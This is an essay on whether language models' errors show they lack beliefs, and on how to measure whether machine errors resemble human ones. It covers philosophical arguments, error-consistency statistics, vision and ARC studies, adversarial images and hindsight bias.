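If a model gets a question wrong because it is imitating someone else, its answer is little evidence of what the model believes. Some philosophers go much further and argue from language models' errors that the models don't think or believe anything at all. Some of these arguments require only that models make many errors, while others require errors that people wouldn't make.

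### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The premises seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think.

"Rational" has a fairly undemanding meaning here. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), who reject the argument, explain that a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. Someone who infers from last night's rain that the ground is wet has inferred correctly, even if a tarpaulin kept the ground dry.

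To support premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine something whose supposed beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is a wildly irrational one. They claim only that thinkers are by and large rational, not that this is a necessary truth. People still count as thinkers on this view, because someone who accepts the bad argument about roses also makes plenty of good inferences, such as concluding that the bank is shut because it is Sunday. Whether people count depends on how many of their inferences go wrong, not on whether we can imagine making the bad ones.

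Stoljar and Zhang base their case for premise 2 on the *use-mention fallacy*, a confusion between words and what the words are about, rather than on errors like the invented court cases. A child commits this fallacy if she says that Paris must be small because it has only five letters. According to Stoljar and Zhang, any beliefs that ChatGPT reasoned from would be about which words tend to follow which, and such beliefs don't support conclusions about France. Suppose a woman who knows no Hungarian learns to predict the next word by studying a million pages of it. She could be very good at this and still have no grounds for believing anything about Hungary.

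ChatGPT would commit this fallacy even when it correctly says that Paris is the capital of France, so the argument would apply equally to a model that never gave a wrong answer. The argument requires nearly all of the model's inferences to be faulty, whether or not the faults resemble human ones.

Stoljar and Zhang allow that ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct. They don't think this much helps the case that ChatGPT thinks, but it seems a large concession, because ChatGPT would still be thinking, even if only about words.

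Gottlieb and colleagues object to premise 1. They point out that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that inferring is a way of thinking, so anything that reasons badly must think. A maths teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. They argue that three very different theories of inference agree on this. On Cameron Buckner's theory, for example, a lioness can infer by judging that a situation resembles earlier ones. She has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. If she attacks one day when the sand is slightly too shallow and gets kicked, she has still made an inference.

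This shows that an irrational thinker is possible, which Stoljar and Zhang needn't deny, but it doesn't show how we would recognise one. The lioness's other hunts make sense, so we can say that she inferred badly in this one. If nothing she did ever made sense, we would have little reason to say that she was inferring at all. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for a system that gets every inference wrong, but much less plausible for one that gets many, but not all, wrong. So the argument depends heavily on whether everything ChatGPT has to reason from is about words.

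### A game board inside a model

An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues suggests that a model trained only on text can represent more than the text. Goldstein and Levinstein use it as their main example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Li's team trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

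The researchers then trained *probes*, small separate programs that use only the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A list of moves shows where each player put a disc, but not which discs changed colour, so the model must have computed information that was not explicit in its training text.

Stoljar and Zhang could reply that an Othello position follows from the list of moves by fixed rules, whereas facts about France don't follow from any list of words. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also cite studies in which a model's representations of colours and directions have a structure that mirrors the real relations between them. They conclude there is strong evidence that language models represent the world.

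They are less sure about beliefs and desires, because these should also produce stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals, and find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

On this approach, inconsistent errors would count most against attributing beliefs and intentions to a system. Suppose a chatbot cooperates in a game when the other player is named Anna but cheats when the player is named Emma, and nothing else differs. If its choices kept changing for reasons like this, it would be hard to attribute any plan to it. But if it kept acting on the same false assumption, its behaviour would be stable enough to explain by a goal and a belief, even if no human would make that assumption.

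### Whether a model has to be consistent

Inconsistency is a fault only in something that ought to be consistent. *Coherence norms* are rules that a person's beliefs should fit together, such as the rule against believing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. *Are language models rational?* distinguishes being *irrational*, which means violating these norms, from being *arational*, which means not being subject to them. A toaster, for example, is arational.

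Coherence norms also apply to how strongly one believes things, and the paper proposes measuring this in a model by the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Suppose that, by this measure, a model believes to degree 0.9 that Paris is in France and to degree 0.4 that it isn't. These add up to 1.3, when they should add up to 1. A person with the same degrees of belief might pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Paris is in France and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't, and she would then lose 30 cents wherever Paris is.

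The case against applying these norms to models rests on the function of their internal states. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states have the function of helping it do that. A false representation of the world performs this function properly if it predicts the text better than a true one. But a false belief is defective simply because it is false, so these states aren't beliefs, and contradictions between them don't violate the norms.

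The argument for applying coherence norms to chatbots is that developers train them further. When people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and training adjusts the model to earn better ratings, its states can acquire the function of being true. The paper concludes that the norms apply to some language models but not others. The same pair of contradictory answers could then be a failing in a chatbot but not in the model it was trained from.

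However, raters can reward only what looks true to them. Training will therefore favour both states that produce true answers and states that produce convincing ones, and these usually coincide. The same difficulty arises with the bacterium whose magnets point both along the magnetic field and away from oxygen. The ratings alone don't determine whether the states' function is to produce true answers or convincing ones.

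If the paper is right, a contradiction can't show that a chatbot lacks beliefs. Either the chatbot has inconsistent beliefs or the norm never applied to it, and we have to look at its training to find out which. It makes no difference whether a person could have contradicted herself in the same way.

### What it takes to correct an error

Gottlieb and colleagues think that language models are probably arational, but that they might think anyway. If you eat fish and then vomit, the smell of that fish may make you feel sick for years, even if you know that the fish wasn't to blame. You can't argue yourself out of this association, but you can weaken it by smelling the fish many times without falling ill (*extinction*) or by pairing the smell with something pleasant (*counterconditioning*). Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change a step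 between two thoughts, the step is probably an association rather than an inference.

The researchers then look at how people change what models do. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it would gradually stop doing so. The researchers count this as extinction. They count training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because a bad score discourages whatever produced the answer. Changing a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words counts as neither, because the change isn't directed at any particular step.

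The remaining way to correct a model is to talk to it. They find this hard to classify, but deny that it works by giving the model reasons. This seems the weakest part of their case. If you tell a pupil that she forgot to carry and she changes her answer from 388 to 408, she has responded to a reason, and chatbots often respond to such comments similarly. They also sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user objects to it, which looks less rational. A more informative test would compare how often a model gives up its answer after a good objection and after an equally confident bad one. If the good objections worked no better, this would support the view that models only associate.

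On this view, no wrong answer, however common or strange, is evidence that a model lacks thoughts. A model correcting an error because someone gave it a good reason would be evidence against the view.

### Too many errors, too extreme or in the wrong places

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take a much more generous view, on which ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They discuss three types of failure that critics use against this:

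- **Hallucinations.** When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it named a man who had supposedly walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975. When they asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no.
- **Planning failures.** Valmeekam and colleagues set puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. GPT-3 produced a workable plan for 1% of them, while people managed 78%.
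- **Fragile reasoning.** In an old riddle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. When Cappelen and Dever changed the riddle so that everything fitted in the boat, ChatGPT still made all the separate trips.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people make these errors too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up, and answer questions about state capitals by saying they have been in a helicopter, yet nobody concludes that these children have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. That claim is too broad, as they more or less accept when they say it is hard to believe that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is of Olympic standard. They therefore consider whether models fail in some way that eight-year-olds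 don't.

One argument is that models make too many errors to have beliefs. This argument relies only on the number of errors, so it no longer holds if that number falls. Cappelen and Dever answer that anyone's failure rate depends on the tasks, and that models may soon do better. Models did improve on the block puzzles. In 2024, Valmeekam's group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a standard set, but only 52.8% when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unrelated words.

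Another argument is that the errors are too extreme for a system that has beliefs. If you ask for the capital of Missouri, "St. Louis" is an understandable mistake, but "grilled cheese sandwiches" suggests that the speaker hasn't understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that an answer like this counts less against the speaker having beliefs once we can explain it. Someone who says "only on Tuesdays" may have thought you were asking about his yoga class. Similarly, they suggest that ChatGPT may have invented a record because it has a compulsion to do what people ask and there was no true record to give. But this explanation attributes a desire to ChatGPT, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has desires.

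The last version of the argument is that the errors come in the wrong places, and it is the only version that depends on their being unlike human errors. If someone adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975, the result of forgetting to carry from the units, we still think she can add. But we may not think so if she says that 1 + 1 = 3. Models sometimes fail at tasks that seem about as easy as 1 + 1. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

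Cappelen and Dever compare language model errors to the hollow mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a face sticking out. The illusion doesn't lead us to conclude that people can't see, since human vision developed in surroundings where faces stick out. A model's normal conditions may depend on its training. This is a good reply if we can identify those conditions without looking at where the model succeeds. For example, if the training text nearly always gives a fact in one direction, we can predict that the model will struggle with the reverse. If "normal" just means "where the model does well", the reply could be used to excuse any error.

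They accept that some failures should lead us to credit a system with less. If a safecracker can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, we can describe his ability more narrowly and still plan a robbery around it. So errors count against their view only if attributing a weaker ability would predict them better. Some critics think that models only recall plans roughly like the one requested. If so, models should succeed on familiar puzzles and fail on disguised ones, which is fairly close to how o1-preview performed.

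The comparison with children shows that a believer can make such errors, but it gives us no positive reason to attribute beliefs to models. We are sure that an eight-year-old has beliefs because of everything else she does, such as looking for her shoes where she left them.

### The robustness strategy

Suppose a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests, but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor may suspect that the student memorised her questions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give this example to illustrate what they call the *robustness strategy* for arguing against attributing mental abilities to models:

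1. If a model has some ability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

The strategy depends on the model failing after a change that shouldn't matter to anyone with the ability. The errors don't have to be alien, since the student's wrong answers may all be ordinary, and there don't have to be many of them overall.

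Grzankowski and colleagues think this can tell us something about what a model can do, but they raise several problems. One is that people's abilities are fragile too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two", without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Models make a similar error with a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. People may be less likely to make the second error, but in both cases a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer.

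It is also hard to say how new a test has to be. If a model has seen a story about a false belief in training, changing the characters' names may not rule out memory. But requiring a completely unfamiliar test may be too strict, since people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem.

Finally, we have to decide which features of human belief are essential to belief in general. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of belief, a model without it has no beliefs, however few errors it makes. On a very permissive account, even a chess computer has beliefs, and hardly any errors could show that a system lacks them.

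For these reasons, Grzankowski and colleagues don't think the strategy refutes the claim that models have mental states, though they accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against that claim. Their objections work better against people who treat one failure as decisive than against the argument above, which concludes only that we should become less confident that models have mental states. If a model keeps failing after trivial changes, and nobody can find another explanation, we should become a lot less confident.

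### When a failure has an excuse

A system's *competence* is what it can do, and its *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion, under limits of memory, time or input. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language. A speaker can know the grammar of English and still lose track of a long sentence. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that we should use this distinction when comparing people with machines, for example by giving both the same limits or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

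Many language models have made the well-known error of miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks called *tokens*, so the word might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", without separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the error to a problem with perception rather than with thinking.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argued in 2024 that evaluations of language models often suffer from *anthropocentric bias*. One form is to assume that whenever a model fails a test of some competence, it lacks that competence. They list other possible causes of failure, including extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference from other processes inside the model. The other form is to assume that if a model succeeds by a different method from ours, its method can't be general.

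Comparisons between models and people can also be unfair. Researchers reported that language models did worse than people on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the people had received training on the task and the models hadn't. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people.

An explanation that blames an error on something other than a lack of competence is useful only if it could turn out to be false. If tokens explain why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters, and it should have similar trouble with other words that it receives in large chunks. If neither is true, the explanation is wrong. Blaming an unknown interfering process instead would make the claim of competence untestable, because the same could be said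 after any failure. A critic who attributes every success to memorisation, without saying what the model must have memorised, makes the denial of competence untestable in the same way.

We also need to check that we haven't helped the model too much. Cappelen and Dever found that ChatGPT solved the riddle with the large boat after they told it to read carefully and not assume the puzzle was familiar. They compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too quickly. But the warning also suggests that the usual answer is wrong. To test for this, we could give the same warning before the original riddle. If ChatGPT still proposes separate trips, it is probably reading more carefully. If it puts everything into a boat that is too small, it was only reacting to the hint.

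An error can be explained as a failure of performance, rather than a lack of belief, equally well whether or not people make similar errors. For example, a language model may misspell a short word because it receives text in chunks rather than single letters. Very few people would misspell a word for that reason, but it is a better explanation than "everyone makes mistakes" because we can test whether the chunks caused the error.

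### Something short of full belief

Most of these arguments treat belief as something a model either has or lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest view. They argue that our habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots gives us some justification for doing so, though contrary evidence can defeat it. They think we can attribute beliefs to models, as we do to dogs, without supposing that those beliefs are just like ours. They recommend much more caution about attributing consciousness, which they consider more demanding.

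Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief explains how a system could partly believe something. He argued in 2002 that believing something means matching a *stereotype*, a pattern of things we expect someone with that belief to do, think and feel. If you believe there is milk in the fridge, you will go there when you want some, say so if asked, and be surprised to find none. Someone who fits only part of the pattern is in between believing and not believing, and the best we can do may be to describe which parts fit.

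Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who learns that a bridge on his way to work is closed and would say so if asked, but keeps driving towards it out of habit. Some of the models that went along with impossible tasks seem similar, since they could state the fact that they ignored in their advice. A model may also feel no surprise, and would then fit even less of Schwitzgebel's pattern, though a philosopher who judges belief by behaviour alone could disregard feelings.

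On this account, an error can count directly against a belief, because believing something partly consists in acting as the stereotype predicts. The more often a system fails to do so, the worse the match. But Schwitzgebel allows for excuses. If Ben drives to the bridge because someone has told him that it has reopened for an hour, his trip doesn't count against his belief that it is usually closed. We know most of the excuses for human errors, but few for a language model's errors, such as getting a sum wrong after reading about the weight of a cat. Errors unlike our own therefore seem to count more heavily against belief at first, but this may change once someone finds out what causes them.

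The graded view can easily become too vague to be wrong, since almost any system "sort of" believes something. It is more useful when it specifies which parts of the pattern a system fits. For example, we could say that a chatbot will state that a car has to be at the car wash, but will ignore this when someone asks whether to walk there. We can check this by asking the question in several new ways.

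## Whether errors can be reliably sorted into human-like and alien

People who say that language models make alien errors usually show a model's wrong answer and leave readers to judge whether a person could have given it. That judgement can be wrong. Many people thought no human would fail the car wash question, but more than a quarter of 10,000 people did. Hägele and colleagues' division of errors into bias and variance can't replace such judgements, because it compares a model only with itself.

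It is also unclear what "human-like" means. Suppose two pupils misspell "necessary", one as "neccessary" and the other as "nesessary". They failed on the same word, but one doubled a letter and the other wrote down what she heard. Their teacher might call only the second error typical of children, and a colleague might disagree. We can therefore ask whether a model and a person fail on the same questions, whether they go wrong in the same way, and whether people agree about which errors are human-like. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to the others.

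### Failing on the same questions

Robert Geirhos and two colleagues proposed error consistency in 2020 as a way to compare which questions two systems fail on. We mark every answer right or wrong and count how often both systems are right or both are wrong. This is their observed agreement. Some agreement is inevitable, since two students who each get 95% of answers right will agree about 90% of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

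kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two systems with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than that, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and they both miss 18 of the same questions. Both are right on 58 questions, so they agree on 76. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43.

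Suppose a better model misses only ten questions, all of which the person also missed. The model and the person agree on 80 questions, expected agreement is 0.66, and kappa is 0.14 / 0.34, or about 0.41. The better model gets the lower score, even though the person shared all of its errors and the other model missed 12 questions that the person got right.

The better model's kappa couldn't have been any higher, because it got 20 more questions right than the person did, so they had to disagree on at least 20. The table shows the highest possible kappa between a person who gets 70% right and models of different accuracies.

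| Model's accuracy | Highest possible agreement | Expected agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 100% | 58% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 90% | 62% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 80% | 66% | 0.41 |
| 98% | 72% | 69% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.00 |

A model can therefore look less human just by getting more answers right. We could try to correct for this by dividing kappa by its highest possible value. The model with 90% accuracy would then score 1, but so would a model with 98% accuracy whose two errors were both on questions the person missed. Both errors would fall on those questions by chance about 9% of the time, so the score would be very weak evidence that the model fails where people do.

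Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read kappa. They imagine a model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the questions and answers the rest independently. Kappa equals the fraction copied if the model and the person have the same accuracy; otherwise it also depends on how much their accuracies differ.

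They therefore advise researchers to choose questions that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the fraction of people's results that the model copied, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret but doesn't remove the ceiling. If a model gets 90% right where people get 50%, it can't have copied more than a fifth of their results, because half of the copied results would be wrong, so its kappa can't exceed 0.2.

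Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the noise by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the questions, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa. With 400 questions, the range covering 95% of the results is still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that earlier studies reported. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 questions per system, which would be hard with reasoning problems; each person in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment answered 55.

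### Blurred pictures and silhouettes

Most research on error consistency is about vision, where researchers can collect many answers quickly. In the best-known dataset, people saw a distorted photograph for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. Someone who takes a blurred bear for a dog may have a false belief about the picture, but she hasn't reasoned badly. We may therefore learn little about errors in reasoning from these results.

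Klein and colleagues reanalysed this dataset and found that people still matched one another better than 52 models matched people. But they couldn't confidently rank the models, because each model's range of likely scores overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. On Brain-Score, a popular ranking of models by their similarity to the brain, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been in second place.

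The match between models and people also depends on the models' input. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to an existing model, without retraining it.

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
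| People | 0.43 | 72% |

The blurring removed more than half of the gap between the model and people. It also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which raised the maximum possible kappa, but this probably explains little of the improvement. With accuracies of 78% and 72% before the blurring, kappa could already have been as high as 0.84, although these averages may hide larger differences for some distortions. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the eye and the early stages of vision blur a briefly seen picture in much the same way. If so, much of the apparent difference in how the model and people recognise objects was only a difference in eyesight. This supports Firestone's advice to give people and machines the same limits before comparing them.

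The cause of a human-like error is also easy to misidentify. Another model, Imagen, had held the record for error consistency at 0.31, and researchers had suggested that this was because it was trained to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels. When they shrank the pictures for their own model to the same size, its error consistency rose to 0.35, even though it can't generate pictures.

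Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people who had identified objects from 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these were as consistent with the people as the people were with one another (an average kappa of 0.49). Claude Opus 4.6 matched the people most closely. They conclude that a model's accuracy and its human-likeness are different properties that can vary independently.

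Some of the models may have failed to match people only because they were too accurate. The people were right 72% of the time on average, so a model that was right more than about 89% of the time could not have reached an agreement score of 0.49, whichever silhouettes it missed. People also differed a lot from one another, with scores for pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. The least similar pair agreed less with each other than most of these models did with the group.

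Some evidence suggests that better models really do differ more from us, or at least from monkeys. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) use activity inside a brain or a model to estimate how strongly each picture looks like, say, a car rather than a chair. They compare these estimates, instead of right and wrong answers, to see whether two systems rate the same pictures as more or less car-like. Two systems can match closely on this measure even if one makes many more errors. The measure is also unaffected by a shared habit of favouring one answer when unsure, which can inflate kappa.

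Two macaques correlated with each other at 0.57, while 43 models correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. The models that did better on a standard image-recognition test were less like the monkeys. The sample of monkeys is small, and they only looked at the pictures rather than sorting them, but the result suggests that the kappa ceiling isn't the only reason accurate models look less human.

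Comparisons based on errors will get harder as models make fewer errors. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six severe image distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph out of small unrelated photographs. The best models already matched or beat the best of the 19 people who took the test.

In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues adapted error consistency to language models and found that more capable models made mistakes more similar to each other's. They compared models with each other rather than with people because they wanted to know whether one model could catch another's errors.

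### Giving the same wrong answer

Kappa treats two systems as agreeing if both fail on a picture of a bear, even if one calls it a dog and the other an oven. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often two systems choose the same wrong category for pictures they both get wrong.

The two measures can give quite different results. When pictures had very low contrast, people tended to fail on the same ones but disagreed about what the pictures showed. When another distortion jumbled the details, people agreed less about which pictures were hard but often chose the same wrong category.

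The models' ranking also depended on how hard the pictures were for people. Convolutional networks, an older type of image model, resembled people more than vision transformers did when the distortion was mild, but less when it was severe. In general, people resembled one another more than any model resembled them. When the distortion was so severe that people were guessing, they had little in common, so models had hardly any human pattern to match.

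### Programs that make the same error

We learn more about how someone went wrong when their answer is more complicated than a single label. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

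In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

The researchers searched for a faulty rule behind each wrong answer, much as Brown and Burton did for subtraction:

1. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. They gave a language model, Gemini, this program and the wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines of the program so that it would produce that answer.
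3. They ran each changed program and kept it only if it did produce the wrong answer, give or take two squares in all but the smallest grids.

The researchers first removed likely misclicks and answers that just copied one of the puzzle's grids. They could reproduce 49% of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts by people. They also tested two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort and Qwen3.5-27B, and could reproduce between 51.5% and 62.8% of the models' errors.

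People and models went wrong in broadly similar ways. Both tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, and GPT-OSS simplified more when it reasoned less. The most common error for both was relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position rather than whether it was the odd one out. This accounted for 45% of the people's reproduced errors and 43% to 64% of the models', though these figures cover different sets of puzzles.

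The researchers also trained simple statistical classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, based on how each faulty program differed from the correct one. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers picked out the human one 65% to 69% of the time (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69), where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, which both solved more puzzles than people did, the figure was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

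This seems to conflict with the vision studies, where the more accurate models often looked less human. But LeGris and colleagues also compared which puzzles were hard for people and for models. Success rates on the 400 puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model setups. So people and models mostly struggled with different puzzles, but when they failed on the same one, their errors were often hard to tell apart.

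The classifiers' failure to distinguish people from the best models is weaker evidence than it sounds. Accurate models make fewer errors, which leaves less data for finding a difference. The classifiers also had only rough information about each program, mainly how many operations of each type it had gained or lost, so a better classifier might find differences they missed.

### What the programs leave out

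About half of the errors had no matching program, and we would most expect to find alien errors among these. If a model filled the grid with something unrelated to the puzzle, its error would probably be in this half. But some of these errors may be quite ordinary. Gemini could change lines of the program but not add any, so the search would often have failed to match the error of a person who came up with an unnecessarily complicated rule.

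LeGris and colleagues in effect used a version of the imaginability criterion with Gemini as the observer, because they included an error in the comparison only if Gemini could generate a way of making it. This may have favoured the kinds of error that Gemini generates most readily.

A person may also have followed a different rule from a program that gives the same answer. Of the human errors that programs reproduced, more than three-quarters matched programs that fit none of the puzzle's examples. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so it would be strange if so many people had settled on rules that contradicted all of them. Some of these people probably had a better rule in mind and applied it badly.

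About 2% of the reproduced errors matched programs that fitted every example and differed from the official rule only on the final grid. It is hard to say that the people who gave these answers made a mistake, because they found a rule that explained everything they had seen, much like Wittgenstein's pupil, who may have been following a different rule for writing numbers.

Gemini also sorted the errors into categories. To test how accurately it did this, the researchers planted 148 errors whose categories they knew. Gemini chose the right category 85% of the time when it was given the exact program behind each error, and 76% of the time when it was given only the wrong answers and had to find the programs itself.

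The drop happened mainly because different programs can produce the same grid. Suppose the correct rule turns a dot into a solid 3 × 3 square of a new colour, but someone's answer leaves the centre in its old colour. She may have recoloured only some of the cells she should have, or she may have forgotten a separate step that fills in the middle. The researchers put these two errors in different categories, but no one can tell from the grid alone which one she made. When the search found a different program from the one they had planted, Gemini chose the planted category only 57% of the time.

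### Asking people to judge

None of these measures requires a person to judge whether an error seems human. To test that judgement directly, we could mix people's and models' errors on the same questions, hide their sources, and ask several judges to sort them independently. We would then check whether the judges agreed with one another and whether they were right.

We can also use kappa to measure the judges' agreement. Suppose two judges each call 80% of the errors human-like, and they agree on 75% of all the errors. They would agree on 68% if they chose independently, so their kappa is only about 0.22.

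Experiments of this kind seem to be rare, but there is more evidence on whether people can predict a machine's errors. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people change their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. For instance, if a model fails an easy sum, most people will expect it to fail a hard one.

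People's expectations of language models were consistent enough for researchers to partly predict them, but the models often didn't behave as expected, so judges can agree with one another and still be wrong about a model. When errors had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people trusted it with, because its successes on other questions had made them overconfident.

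### Images that fool machines

The best-known dispute about predicting machine errors concerns *adversarial images*, which researchers design to make a machine give a wrong answer. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues created patterns that an image-recognition network classified with great confidence as familiar objects, although people saw only abstract shapes or what looked like television static. For example, the network labelled a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus.

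Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone doubted that these errors were as alien as they seemed. In a 2019 paper, they showed people 48 of the patterns, each with the machine's label and another label chosen at random, and asked them to guess which label was the machine's. People were right about 74% of the time, and nearly everyone did better than chance. People also did better than chance on several other types of adversarial image.

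Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement between people and machines was much weaker than Zhou and Firestone's results suggested. Someone choosing between "school bus" and "strawberry" can pick "school bus" just because the pattern is yellow. When Zhou and Firestone let people choose from all 48 labels, they picked the machine's label only about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. In their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement depended heavily on the choice of images and labels, and they found no agreement for images made by some well-known methods.

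Both sides seem to be right about their own experiments. People can often see why a pattern might get a certain label once they see the label, but they would rarely come up with it themselves. In terms of the four earlier meanings of "could imagine", Zhou and Firestone tested a weak form of prediction. They didn't show that anyone would make the same error, since nobody in their experiment mistook the stripes for a real bus.

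Zhou and Firestone reply that we can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog, but the network had no way to make this distinction. It had to choose from a fixed list of objects that didn't include "stripes that look a bit like a bus". A person who had to choose from the same list might give the same answer. In that case, the seemingly alien error comes partly from the form of the question.

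Other adversarial images are ordinary photographs with small changes that people hardly notice. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that researchers had altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even though it didn't look like a cat at all. This suggests people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns. But a small bias towards one image in a forced choice is very different from confidently classifying a vase as a cat, as a network can.

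### Why explained errors seem imaginable

Seeing the label makes the machine's error easier to understand, and an explanation can do the same. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, but gave different people different endings. He then asked them to rate how likely each outcome was, as they would have without knowing what happened. Compared with people who hadn't heard a given ending, those who had still rated it as more likely, an effect called *hindsight bias*.

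Lee Ross and three colleagues found in 1977 that explaining an event can make it seem more likely, even if it never happened. They gave people a real patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient might later have, for example, killed himself. Afterwards, these people thought the event was more likely than did people who hadn't been asked to explain it, although they knew the researchers had made it up.

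This is a serious problem for anyone who judges errors by whether she can imagine making them. Suppose someone tells you that a model answered 185 to the kiwi problem because "but five of them" sounds like the start of a subtraction. You may feel that you could have made the error yourself. But you might have felt the same if the model had answered 195 and someone had said it counted the five small kiwis as extra.

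We could test for this by including errors that nobody has made. VanLehn's star bugs would be ideal, because they are faulty ways of subtracting that experts don't expect any child to use. We could write an equally plausible explanation for each star bug and each real bug, then ask judges which errors a child might make. If the judges couldn't tell them apart, what they can imagine after reading an explanation would be very weak evidence that an error is human-like.

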